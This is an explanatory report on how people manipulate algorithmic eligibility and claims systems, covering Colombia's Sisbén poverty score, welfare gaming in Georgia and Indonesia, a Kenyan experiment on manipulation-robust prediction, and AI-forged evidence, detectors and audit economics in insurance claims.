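Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the break in scores at 47. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and a simulation of them produced no break at 47. Scores calculated from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, also showed no break there. Colombia's 1999 recession doesn't explain the break, because a recession makes people poorer on both sides of the line. Getting better at finding poor neighbourhoods would have shifted the whole distribution instead of breaking it at one point, and the mix of richer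 and poorer neighbourhoods that officials visited stayed fairly constant.

Bunching doesn't show who cheated. A family with a score of 46 may have answered every question truthfully, so an agency that cut off everyone just below the line would wrongly find many families guilty of fraud. The pattern also looks the same whether the family lied, the interviewer helped, a clerk changed the answers or a politician ordered the change. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed other people's children for the interview.

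Other patterns in the data suggest that officials were involved. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had usually altered the answers, not the final number. They also looked for municipalities where an unusually large share of families interviewed in the same month had virtually identical answers. They identified about 415,000 people this way, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of people in the 1993 survey. Officials recorded 91% of these interviews after 1997.

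One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all scored 31 and had the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, as well as the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Neighbours could not have produced these records just by sharing answers. Because 31 is far below the cut-off of 47, an agency that looked only for a break in the scores at the cut-off would have missed this fraud.

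In their working paper, Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. They put the cost at around 7% of the health and social security budget. But they acknowledge that the score could misclassify people as poor or not poor. The manipulation did some good if the people whose scores officials lowered were in need, but took money from people who needed it more if they got insurance for their political connections.

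### When households do it themselves

Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance programme pays cash to poor households based on a similar score. In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found evidence that the households themselves were influencing their scores. The payment falls in steps as the score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. Scores from households' first assessments were spread smoothly around that point, but the latest scores, which include reassessments, bunch just below it.

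A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new assessment after a year. About 10% of households just below 65,000 did so, compared with 30% of those just above. The welfare agency also orders reassessments, for example when a child is born, and these showed no jump at 65,000. This comparison reveals more than bunching alone because it separates the households' decisions from the agency's.

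Households that asked for a second interview were much less likely to report livestock at it. Their land and the quality of their homes, which are harder to hide, did not change. McConnell and Millán-Quijano conclude that families probably sold or concealed animals before the inspector arrived. A family that hides a cow is gaming the score, but one that sells it has become poorer in assets and may have given up income to qualify.

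The households that responded to the cut-off were more often rural, and somewhat poorer than others near the line. Families in the sample had an income of about $100 a month, including benefits. McConnell and Millán-Quijano measure manipulation by requests for reassessment, but honest families just above the line also have the most reason to get a mistake corrected. They estimate that manipulation raised spending on the households they studied by at least 25%, though some of that money may have gone to families whose first score was wrong.

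An experiment in Indonesia tested whether people hide or give up possessions that count against them. For *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2018), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to add questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards to a census used to target benefits, but only in randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, though the difference later faded. Television sales did not change, so some people probably kept buying televisions but stopped reporting them. Asking about a possession could therefore make a benefit agency's data less accurate, even if it doesn't change what families buy.

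### A secret formula and more databases

Colombia introduced a second version of Sisbén in 2003, with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. It also restricted interviews and the award of benefits before elections in some municipalities. These changes addressed the abuses by officials, but Camacho and Conover cite 2008 work by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documented manipulation by individuals under the second version.

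The fourth version, which the government began designing in 2016, added a prediction of each person's capacity to earn income, according to Lopez (2020) in *Experimenting with poverty*, a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma. The planning department had noticed that the share of people with low scores was rising while measured poverty fell. The prediction makes mistakes harder to correct, because a woman who can show an official her dirt floor cannot easily show that she earns less than people with her profile usually do.

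The department also planned to compare people's answers with at least 34 public and private databases, including tax, pension, health and property records. In an early comparison with pension and health records, it marked 653,000 cases as "under verification" because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. It publicised the most striking examples, such as registered people with very large salaries. The 653,000 cases include an unknown number of mistakes, since either database could be wrong. A 2018 agreement with the credit-rating company Experian gave the department access to income estimates, but Experian accepted no liability for their quality.

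A person marked in this way keeps their benefits at first. Under a 2017 decree, the planning department tells the local authority, which is supposed to inform the person and then either remove the record or order a new interview. But the permitted reasons for marking someone include "any other inconsistency" the department identifies, so an honest person has little idea what to disprove. The questionnaire also carries a warning that false answers found through these comparisons can lead to exclusion and legal action.

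When Karisma asked how the new score worked, the department replied that the information was confidential. It argued that disclosure could lead people to falsify their records and could endanger "the macroeconomic and financial stability of the country". The claim about the economy seems exaggerated, but the concern about fraud has a basis in what happened in 1998.

Still, that episode is weaker support for secrecy than it first appears. The planning department had given the formula to officials who also controlled the data, and some of the worst fraud depended more on that control than on knowing the formula. Anyone able to enter 45,000 nearly identical interviews could also have invented very poor families without the formula. Independent data entry and a simple search for repeated answers would have done more than secrecy to stop this fraud. Secrecy is more useful against families like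 the one in the example, who could otherwise work out that hiding one appliance is enough.

Secrecy also harms honest people. In a submission to the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Karisma and the campaign group Privacy International argued that Sisbén blocks some of the most vulnerable people from help, and that in practice people cannot count on getting an interview or correcting their data. They also cited a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court that people lacked adequate means to challenge their classification. The rapporteur later urged that classification not lead to automatic or immediate exclusion. Lopez adds that some people refused to be interviewed because they feared their score would change, which may have deprived eligible families of benefits.

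The two groups want independent audits of the algorithm, better ways to correct data and a right to object to automated decisions. Lopez also wants people to receive an explanation of their score and, if the department flags an inconsistency, to learn which databases it used. The government could grant much of this without publishing the formula. Telling a man that a pension database lists him as dead lets him correct the error without revealing how many points an appliance is worth. An auditor could also test the formula in confidence. Explaining every score in detail would be riskier, because people could compare explanations and work out the weights.

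During the pandemic, the government used its databases to choose people for a new payment, Ingreso Solidario, without asking them to apply. CHRGJ's *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm*, an account from a human rights centre at New York University, describes how the programme aimed to reach 2.9 million people and paid many of them within weeks. Because there was no application form, people had no new answers to falsify. But people who were left out had no refusal to appeal, and recipients tended to see the money as a lucky gift rather than a right.

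Many eligible families still receive nothing. Researchers at Uniandes, a university in Bogotá, used 2023 survey data to estimate that the cash programme Familias en Acción missed 79% to 84% of eligible families with children. For Renta Ciudadana, another cash programme, the figure was 69% to 71%. These figures reflect failures anywhere in the programmes, and a wrong score is only one possible cause. Even so, they make it hard to justify a system that puts most of its effort into finding people who should not receive benefits.

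### The Universal Income Registry

Colombia is now replacing Sisbén with a Universal Income Registry (RUI, its Spanish initials). Decree 875 of 2024, published by Función Pública, sets out a three-phase transition. The transition began in Bogotá on 1 July 2026 (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*), and the registry compares data from 47 public bodies. A public access point called the Ventanilla Social opened on 1 August, according to El Universal's *Sisbén evoluciona al RUI* (2026).

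The transition soon affected many people's classifications. In September, Yepes Vidal (2026) reported in *Más de 119.000 hogares de Antioquia tienen nueva clasificación del Sisbén* that over 119,000 households in Antioquia had a new classification and that an adjustment period would last until July 2027. On 3 December, Amnesty International published *Colombia* (2026), a report on Sisbén and barriers to social protection, subtitled "Exclusión calculada" (calculated exclusion). Rodríguez Rincón's *Sisbén* (2026) covered Amnesty's analysis of why benefits fail to reach many people who could receive them, and of the algorithm's part in this.

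The new registry should make some kinds of cheating harder. A mayor's staff can alter an interview form more easily than a tax record, and a family cannot hide a salary that an employer has already reported. Where the data come from such records, knowing the formula is much less useful for cheating, so there is less reason to keep it secret. In August 2025, however, Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios Karisma Directriz* (2025) still described the classification algorithm as confidential.

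Public records contain much less information about people paid in cash. Lopez cites official figures from 2019 showing that 47% of Colombian workers had informal jobs. The decree lets the planning department use people's own declarations of income, which gives these workers a way to be counted but also lets them understate what they earn. The department could check a sample of declarations with home visits, but an irregular cash income is hard to verify even in person. If an honest street vendor's declaration conflicts with a credit company's estimate, she needs to be told, and to have someone consider her explanation before her benefits stop.

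## A field experiment in Kenya that paid people to game an algorithm

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) first reported a field experiment in Kenya involving 1,557 people. The researchers paid people to game an algorithm, so they could observe gaming directly, whereas researchers in Colombia had to infer cheating from patterns in the poverty scores.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) designed the experiment to resemble digital credit. Kenyan lenders offer small loans through phone apps and decide who gets one based on data about how each customer uses their phone. In the October version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the economists mention a fraudster who studied one lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so their app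 paid out small sums of cash instead.

### Paying for one behaviour at a time

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a behavioural research centre in Nairobi, to recruit adults who owned smartphones. Participants answered a survey about their income, marital status and other characteristics, took a short intelligence test and installed the app. The app logged calls, texts, battery level, location and the use of other apps, which gave the researchers over 1,000 measures of behaviour.

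According to the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), about a third of participants in each of the first 19 weeks received a small flat payment with no task attached. These control weeks showed how people used their phones when their pay didn't depend on it. The other participants each got an offer for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text they sent after 6pm. The app drew the amount at random, and occasionally it deducted money instead. Because the offers were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments.

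From these responses, the researchers estimated the manipulation cost of 64 behaviours. They assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* costs ½*cd*², where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. The table shows what it would cost a person with ordinary technical skills to increase a behaviour by ten in a week, based on their estimates of *c*.

| Behaviour | Cost of ten more in a week |
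| --- | --- |
| Texts sent | 2 cents |
| Texts received | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 56 cents |
| Different people who text you | $3.02 |
| Seconds in your average evening call | $9,881 |

Because the cost rises with the square of the change, sending 20 extra texts would cost four times as much as sending ten. Texts cost the least to change, and behaviours that need other people's cooperation usually cost more. But when the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, and Björkegren and colleagues suggest that they were asking their contacts to ring them.

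The estimated cost of lengthening evening calls by ten seconds is $9,881, more than anyone would really have to spend, because payments had hardly any measurable effect on call length and the estimation method pushes costs upwards when the evidence of a response is weak. By the same calculation, using the Gmail app on one more day a week would cost $2.16, although opening an app takes seconds. The estimates therefore reflect how strongly people reacted to an offer that week, which depends partly on whether they noticed it and thought it worth the bother.

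The assumption about costs held up fairly well. If costs rise with the square of the change in behavior, doubling the payment should double the response. Björkegren and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although people seemed to react less to deductions than to rewards.

Gaming a rule was also twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier on average, so most of the variation came from things the researchers could not see beforehand.

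### Fitting the rule to the behaviour it causes

Suppose that a rule pays *α* + *βx*′, where *x*′ is the behaviour the app records, *β* is the weight on it and *α* is a fixed amount. A person's natural behaviour, the level in an unpaid week, is *x*. One more action earns her *β* and costs her *c*(*x*′ − *x*), which grows as she moves further from her habits. She stops when the two are equal, so

*x*′ = *x* + *β*/*c*

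With several behaviours, *x*, *x*′ and *β* become lists of numbers, and the cost *c* becomes a matrix, *C*. Its diagonal holds the cost of changing each behaviour, and the other entries describe how changing one behaviour makes another easier or harder to change. The response becomes *x*′ = *x* + *C*⁻¹*β*, where *C*⁻¹ is the inverse of *C*. The researchers did not have enough data to estimate the entries off the diagonal, so they set them to zero. Each behaviour then shifts by its weight divided by its cost.

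Let *y* be the payment that the decision-maker would make if it knew the truth about a person. Ordinary regression chooses *α* and *β* to minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *β*·*x*)², as if people would go on behaving naturally. The robust method minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*·(*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*))²

Here *β* appears twice, because the weights determine both what each behaviour earns and how far people change it. For any candidate weights, a computer can predict how everyone in the training data would behave in response and calculate the error. The decision-maker doesn't know how good a new applicant is at gaming, so the method averages over random draws from the estimated spread of gaming ability.

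A case with one behaviour shows why the robust weight is lower. Suppose that the ideal payment equals natural behaviour, which has a variance of 1. The ease of manipulation, 1/*c*, varies independently of it with a variance of 0.5. A person's payment then includes *β*²/*c* that she has gained by gaming. The rule can subtract the average gain through *α*, but it can't correct for differences between people. The average squared error is

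(1 − *β*)² + 0.5*β*⁴

The first term is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second is the error from uneven gaming.

| Weight | Error from underweighting real differences | Error from uneven gaming | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

A naive decision-maker uses a weight of 1, which would be perfect if nobody gamed the rule. The error is lowest where 1 − *β* = *β*³, at about 0.68. If the decision-maker instead refits an ordinary regression every time people respond, the weight settles at 0.77. Frankel and Kartik describe going below that point as flattening the rule. (Refitting settled at 0.68 in the earlier example based on their work, because gaming ability varied twice as much there.)

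If two people have the same natural behaviour but one has an ease of 0.3 and the other 1.7, they deserve the same payment, yet at a weight of 1 their payments differ by 1.4. At a weight of 0.68 the gap shrinks to 0.65, because both inflate less and each unit of inflation adds less to the payment. But someone whose ideal payment is 2 above the average now gets only 1.36 above it, so people with the strongest cases lose the most from the lower weight.

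If everyone found gaming equally easy, the second term would vanish and a weight of 1 would again be perfectly accurate, because the rule could subtract the same amount from every payment. Gaming would still harm the participants. If everyone's ease is 1, each puts in effort worth half a unit to receive the same payment as if nobody had gamed the rule, and anyone who refuses to game it is underpaid by 1.

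The method made a similar adjustment to the rule for guessing incomes. People with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the standard rule paid 0.625 shillings for each call made and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. Dividing these weights by the estimated costs implies that a typical participant who knew the rule would send 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The robust rule cut the deduction for texts by almost three quarters but the payment for calls by only 13%. It also replaced a small payment for texts received with a deduction for evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate.

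Excluding everything that people can easily change discards useful information, and in simulations by Björkegren and colleagues it did worse than keeping such behaviours at a lower weight. Frequent refitting can also produce large errors. In one simulation, designed so that gaming would matter a great deal, an ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting made the rule swing between two sets of weights, with errors of about 1,500 and 4,200 in the early rounds, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

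### What disclosure cost

In the last eight weeks of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use resembled that of a certain kind of person. One message offered the money if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Other rules predicted intelligence, marital status, technical skills, number of friends or level of phone use. The researchers randomly varied whether participants faced a standard or a robust rule, and whether the app showed them the rule. Those who saw it got the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much different behaviour would earn.

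People who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong. Across all the secret rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When the app disclosed the rule, 75% went in the rewarded direction, although only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount.

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a rule paid someone and what it should have paid, given the person's true characteristics. The table gives the average over all the rules.

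| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody paid for behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Paid, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Paid, rule disclosed (predicted) | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Paid, rule disclosed (actual) | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Moving from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one raised error by 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 points. The robust method therefore removed 59% of the error added by disclosure, but the standard error was 18.7 points, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. In the 2020 version, the robust rule's loss was about 8%.

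The 9.3% figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the standard rule that a decision-maker might otherwise have kept secret. The robust rule's error was 11% higher when it was disclosed than when it was secret. If nobody had gamed the rules, the robust rule would have been about 2% less accurate than the standard one, a small loss in exchange for protection against gaming.

The robust rule's advantage after disclosure is the best-supported result. The 51-cent difference has a *p*-value of 0.021, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The advantage also held when Björkegren and colleagues checked for learning from earlier offers. Among people whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in the rule they faced, they found errors of $4.68 for the disclosed standard rule and $4.11 for the robust one.

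The 23% loss in accuracy from disclosure does not appear in the same check. In that sample, the standard rule did worse when it was secret (an error of $5.12) than when it was disclosed. The standard error on that figure is 45 cents, so the result is too imprecise to show that disclosure helped, but it is a reason not to treat the 23% as settled.

The model also overestimated how much gaming would harm the standard rules, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules was close. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage heavy gaming, and may not need precise estimates of the cost of gaming.

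### From phone use to insurance and benefit claims

The 23% might have been lower for characteristics chosen at random. The researchers picked ones for which the standard and robust methods gave clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that this favours rules sensitive to manipulation.

Some of the rules also had little accuracy to lose. Phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The intelligence rule was supposed to pay $10 to people who scored above the median and nothing to the rest, so paying everyone $5 would give an error of about $5. The standard rule had an expected error of $4.97 even without gaming. An insurer's data on a damaged car should predict repair costs much better than phone behaviour predicted intelligence, so gaming could reduce accuracy by more.

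The stakes were small as well. The average payment was about the size of a typical digital loan, but most of it didn't depend on what people did. The disclosed standard rule for income paid an average of 334 shillings, of which 301 were fixed. By the researchers' cost estimates, a typical participant who responded perfectly would have gained about 5 shillings (5 cents) a week, and the effort would have offset half of that. Disclosing this rule raised its error by less than 4%. Other rules left more room for gaming, but none offered a gain close to the $30,000 the fraudster took or to years of benefit payments.

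Each offer lasted a week, so participants had little time to discover the best tricks or learn them from friends. In Colombia, by contrast, cheating on the poverty score kept growing for years after officials learned the formula. A permanent rule would probably attract more gaming than these weekly offers, even with the same money at stake.

The rules were also unusually easy to understand. Each used at most three behaviours, to fit on a small phone screen. A claims system that examines photographs and medical records can't be explained that simply. Disclosing how it works might therefore help an ordinary claimant less than disclosure helped the participants in Kenya, while someone with the skill or software to test the system could still benefit a lot. Payments in the experiment also rose smoothly with each call or text, whereas many claims are either approved or refused, which concentrates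 gaming near the cut-off.

The researchers invited participants to game the rules, so they did nothing wrong by doing so. With a real insurer, some claimants would refuse to exaggerate and others would fear prosecution, so the same reward might lead to less gaming than the experiment suggests.

The largest difference between the experiment and a real claim is that a claimant can forge evidence. The app recorded what happened on the phone, so a participant who wanted credit for 20 more calls had to make them. Large changes therefore took much more effort than small ones, and the method relies on that difference. Forging an invoice may take the same effort whatever sum it shows, so an insurer using the method would need to model the effort differently.

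An insurer would also struggle to measure the costs of gaming its algorithm, because it can't pay randomly chosen customers to fake their claims and see what they send. As an alternative to an experiment, Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much Kenyans would change their phone use for a given payment, and built rules from the answers. The guesses correlated only modestly (0.30) with the measured costs, but they produced an income rule with a predicted error of $3.64 after disclosure, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the one based on the experiment. For intelligence, the guesses made no difference. Fraud investigators could answer similar questions about invoices and photographs, which they see every day.

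## AI-made photos and documents in motor and home insurance claims

Forged evidence particularly concerns motor and home insurers because they settle many claims from photos that policyholders take themselves. Photos cost less than an inspector's visit and let insurers pay honest claimants sooner. But software can misread genuine photos, and an insurer that doesn't know how often this happens may mistake the software's errors for fraud.

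### How software assesses a photograph of a damaged car

Hogale and colleagues built a seven-step system for car damage. A specialised model first marks the damaged areas pixel by pixel (segmentation). Ordinary code then estimates the size of the damage, the parts affected and a rough repair cost, and looks up what the policy covers. A vision-language model uses the photograph, the marked areas and a summary to write a claim letter and a damage report. Finally, the same model uses text alone to assess cover and propose what to do next. An error in the first step can affect all the later ones.

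That step is difficult because scratches and cracks occupy so little of a picture. Hogale and colleagues used CarDD, a public collection of more than 4,000 photographs of damaged cars, in which over 90% of the cracks cover a very small area. An existing segmentation model scored 57% overall on a measure of how well a model finds and outlines damage, but only 34% for scratches and 17% for cracks. One common training method makes a model concentrate on the pixels it is least sure about, and a model trained this way detected no tiny damage at all.

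A small vision-language model did no better when it had to find the damage itself. It mistook reflections for damage, missed long, thin scratches and gave inconsistent answers for nearly identical crops of a picture. An insurer that relied on it might pay for a dent that was only the reflection of a fence. If the model missed a real crack, an honest driver's description would seem exaggerated. In the full system, 4% of the language-model steps failed because pictures with many small areas of damage produced more text than the model could take in. Pictures of hail-damaged cars might often cause this problem.

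The small model had 2 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 perform. An insurer can test its own system on claims that inspectors have already confirmed. Until it does, it should not treat a mismatch between a description and a photograph as a sign of fraud.

### What insurers have counted

Aviva, a large British insurer, identified more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, which it calls a record. Its figures included Direct Line, an insurer it bought that July, for the first time, so the total alone doesn't show that fraud increased. Without Direct Line, the value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%, and detected home insurance fraud rose by 15%.

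Aviva reports a growing number of claims backed by AI-generated images and altered documents, particularly in motor insurance, but it doesn't say how many. Much of the fraud it describes, such as inflated repair bills and exaggerated injuries, doesn't require AI. In its one detailed example, fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and claimed £470,000. The case collapsed when video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene.

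The OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), a machine-written summary in a register of AI incidents, nevertheless attributes the whole sum to criminals using AI tools. Aviva's own account doesn't support this.

Figures for detected fraud also leave out forgeries that succeeded. *How developments in AI are impacting claims fraud* (2024), by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites an industry count of 72,600 fraudulent claims detected in Britain in 2022 and says the true number was probably much higher. A rise in detected fraud may mean that there is more fraud or that insurers have become better at finding it.

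Verisk, which sells anti-fraud tools, surveyed 300 claims managers at US insurers and related firms (Verisk, 2026). Almost all of them (99%) had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and 66% believed that digital media fraud often or very often goes undetected. These answers show that the problem is widespread among insurers, but not how common it is among claims, because the 99% includes any manager who has seen even one altered invoice in 20,000 claims as well as those who see them every day.

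The voice-analysis firm Clearspeed, which also has a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned a study of what insurers tell investors and regulators. *Insurers Filed Deepfakes Under Cybersecurity. The Risk Walked Into The Claims File* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the study covered 76 filings from 49 insurers and reinsurers. Six companies mentioned deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of people or events, but only as a cybersecurity risk, and none connected them with the evidence for claims. This could mean that insurers have overlooked the danger or that their losses are still too small to report.

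Verisk also surveyed 1,000 US consumers. Of these, 36% thought there was a fair chance that they would break an insurer's rules by making a minor edit to support a claim. Only 15% found it acceptable to edit a photo to exaggerate damage, 13% to create a picture of damage that never happened, and 11% to change the amount on an invoice or receipt. People who approve of something in a survey may never do it, especially as 60% of respondents expected legal action or criminal charges if an insurer caught someone altering evidence.

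### When a false claim pays

Suppose that a policyholder invents a loss of £1,500. If the insurer catches him, he gets nothing and loses £2,000 through a cancelled policy, dearer insurance and the risk of prosecution. Forging the evidence costs *c*, whether or not it works. If the insurer catches him with probability *q*, his average gain is

1,500(1 − *q*) − 2,000*q* − *c*

The false claim is therefore profitable unless *q* exceeds (1,500 − *c*)/3,500. If he has to pay a dishonest garage £500 for a convincing invoice and photographs, a 29% chance of detection is enough to deter him. If an AI tool produces them for free, the insurer needs to catch 43% of false claims to deter him.

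The economist Robert Townsend introduced the theory of costly state verification in 1979. When checking a report costs money, it is usually best to check only some reports, so an insurer has to decide which claims to audit and how many.

Suppose an audit costs £75 and always reveals the truth. Auditing saves the insurer money only if more than 5% of claims are false, since 5% of £1,500 is £75. If fewer are false, the insurer stops auditing and more people cheat, but if more are false, it audits every claim and cheating becomes unprofitable. The two sides reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its behaviour, when 5% of claims are false and the insurer audits just enough claims to make cheating break even.

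| | Audits catch every forgery | Audits catch 60% of forgeries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 8.3% |
| Share audited if forging costs £500 | 29% | 48% |
| Share audited if forging is free | 43% | 71% |

In this model, when evidence becomes easier to forge, the insurer audits more claims and the share of false claims stays the same. About 95% of the extra audits fall on honest claimants. A harsher penalty reduces the number of audits but also leaves the amount of fraud unchanged.

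Fraud increases if AI makes forgeries good enough to pass an audit. When audits catch only 60% of forgeries, each audit of a false claim saves £900 on average instead of £1,500, so a £75 audit is worthwhile only if at least 8.3% of claims are false. If audits caught fewer than 43% of them, even auditing every claim would not deter people who could forge evidence for free.

The insurer would do better if it could commit to auditing a fixed share of claims. Checking slightly more than 43% would deter all false claims and cost about £32,000 for every 1,000 honest ones. Without that commitment, there would be about 53 false claims for every 1,000 honest ones, and fraud and audits together would cost about £79,000. But once the policy has deterred everyone, each £75 audit looks like a waste, and a manager with a budget to meet will want to stop. Pierre Picard found in *Auditing claims in the insurance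 market with fraud* (1996) that some fraud persists when insurers cannot commit to auditing.

Insurers can also target audits at claims with certain warning signs. Georges Dionne, Florence Giuliano and Picard showed in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (2009) that this is the best policy, and that the insurer must again commit to it in advance. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of forged claims and 5% of honest ones, and that forging is free. The insurer can then deter fraud by auditing about half of the flagged claims, which would affect 24 of every 1,000 honest claimants, compared with 429 if it audited at random. If forgers improve until the detector flags only 30% of their claims, the insurer has to audit every flagged claim and 18% of the others, which would affect about 225 of every 1,000 honest claimants.

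The model assumes that many people would cheat if it paid. If so few are willing to cheat that false claims can never exceed 3% of all claims, an insurer that audits only when doing so saves money will not audit at all, and every false claim will succeed. The 5% is therefore a ceiling on fraud when audits always detect false claims, and the real figure may be well below it because most policyholders are honest.

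### Detecting AI-made images

The best detectors are now very good at recognising images made entirely by AI. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on pictures from social media and other online sources, and on a set from recent generators including GPT-4o. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of genuine photographs and the share of AI images that a detector identifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

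| Detector | Pictures from online sources | Recent generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | 56.5% | 61.9% |
| AIDE | 57.0% | 67.2% |
| DDA | 86.3% | 70.1% |
| ARA | 97.2% | 87.1% |
| PE-SPC | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| MoEViE-SPC | 98.5% | 93.1% |

The last two detectors use the method that Cai and colleagues propose. It starts with a model trained on captioned pictures, some of them described as AI-generated, so the model can already connect the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" with features of images. The method then adjusts these connections using labelled examples. All the AI images in those examples came from one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, so high scores on other generators suggest that the detector has learned something more general than the quirks of that tool.

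The choice of detector matters, since two of the older ones did little better than guessing on pictures from online sources. Insurers may not always choose well, as 58% of those in Verisk's survey used general consumer tools to detect AI images, and 35% named too many false positives among their main challenges.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how often a detector wrongly flags genuine photographs, which is the error that matters most to honest claimants. A score of 98.5% could mean that a detector wrongly flags 3% of genuine photographs and misses no AI-made ones, or the reverse. If only one photograph in 100 were AI-made, most flags would be wrong even from a detector that made each error 1.5% of the time.

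Many false claims would also involve a genuine photograph with a small change, such as a dent added to a car. Nearly all of that picture is authentic, so a detector that scores well on wholly AI-made images might still miss the edit. Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, trained a model to decide whether someone had altered a picture and to draw a box around the change. In training, the model earned a fixed reward for recognising an authentic picture. For an altered one, its reward depended on how closely its box matched the actual edit, so it gained little by calling a picture fake without finding the change. A second model then outlined the altered pixels.

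This system detected edits more accurately than four earlier methods on every dataset tested. The test pictures came from collections also used to train it, so it might do worse on edits made with a new tool. Still, an outline is more useful to a claims handler than a score alone. If the outline surrounds the dent, the handler has a reason to investigate, but if it surrounds a number plate that the driver blurred for privacy, the edit has no bearing on the claim.

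Harmless edits are probably common. In Verisk's survey, 52% of consumers thought it acceptable to adjust a photograph's brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 41% thought the same of repairing a blurry one. An AI tool that sharpens a blurred dent may add false details, even though the owner only wants to show the real damage. Of the insurers, 53% believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photographs or documents don't realise that it may count as fraud.

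People are poor at spotting AI-made images, though there is little evidence from insurance claims. The OECD's *Airbnb warns holidaymakers of AI-generated rental scams* (2025) summarises research that found nearly two-thirds of travellers could not tell which pictures of holiday rentals were AI-made. Claims handlers have more practice with photographs of damage, but only 32% of the insurers in Verisk's survey were very confident that they could identify deepfakes, compared with 58% for edits to real photographs or videos. The survey did not test accuracy, so insurers may be better or worse at this than they think.

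### Two disputed damage claims at Airbnb

Two disputes at the holiday rental company Airbnb show how such evidence can affect the person accused of causing damage. Hosts can ask Airbnb to reimburse them for damage and to recover the money from the guest. Airbnb's *Host Damage Protection Terms* state that this guarantee is not insurance, but Airbnb still has to assess photos and invoices much as an insurer does.

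The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) describes an academic from London who rented a flat in Manhattan and left early because she felt unsafe in the area. The host accused her of causing more than £12,000 of damage. His evidence included photographs of a cracked coffee table, and he complained of a stained mattress and damage to a sofa, a television and other appliances.

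Airbnb told her that it had carefully reviewed the photographs and that she would have to pay £5,314. She appealed, noting that the damage looked different in two pictures of the same table, and offered testimony from someone who had been with her when she left. Airbnb accepted the appeal five days after the newspaper asked about the case. It first credited her account with £500, later offered £854, and finally refunded the full £4,269 cost of her booking. Airbnb warned the host that it would remove him if it received another similar report.

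Nobody publicly established why the pictures differed. The guest believed that the host had altered them or generated them with AI, and Airbnb told the host only that it could not verify them. Later accounts presented her suspicion as fact. Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* reports that the host used AI to manipulate the images, and Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb's April 20 Terms Update* calls the photographs "AI-fabricated".

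The outcome gave hosts little reason to be careful. In the audit model, a false claim that is worth *G*, costs *c* to make and carries a penalty of *L* if caught pays unless the chance of detection exceeds (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). If a host can forge pictures for free and risks only a warning, this threshold is 100%, so a false claim is worthwhile if it has any chance of success. The threat of removal raises the penalty for a second attempt, especially for a host with a profitable business to lose.

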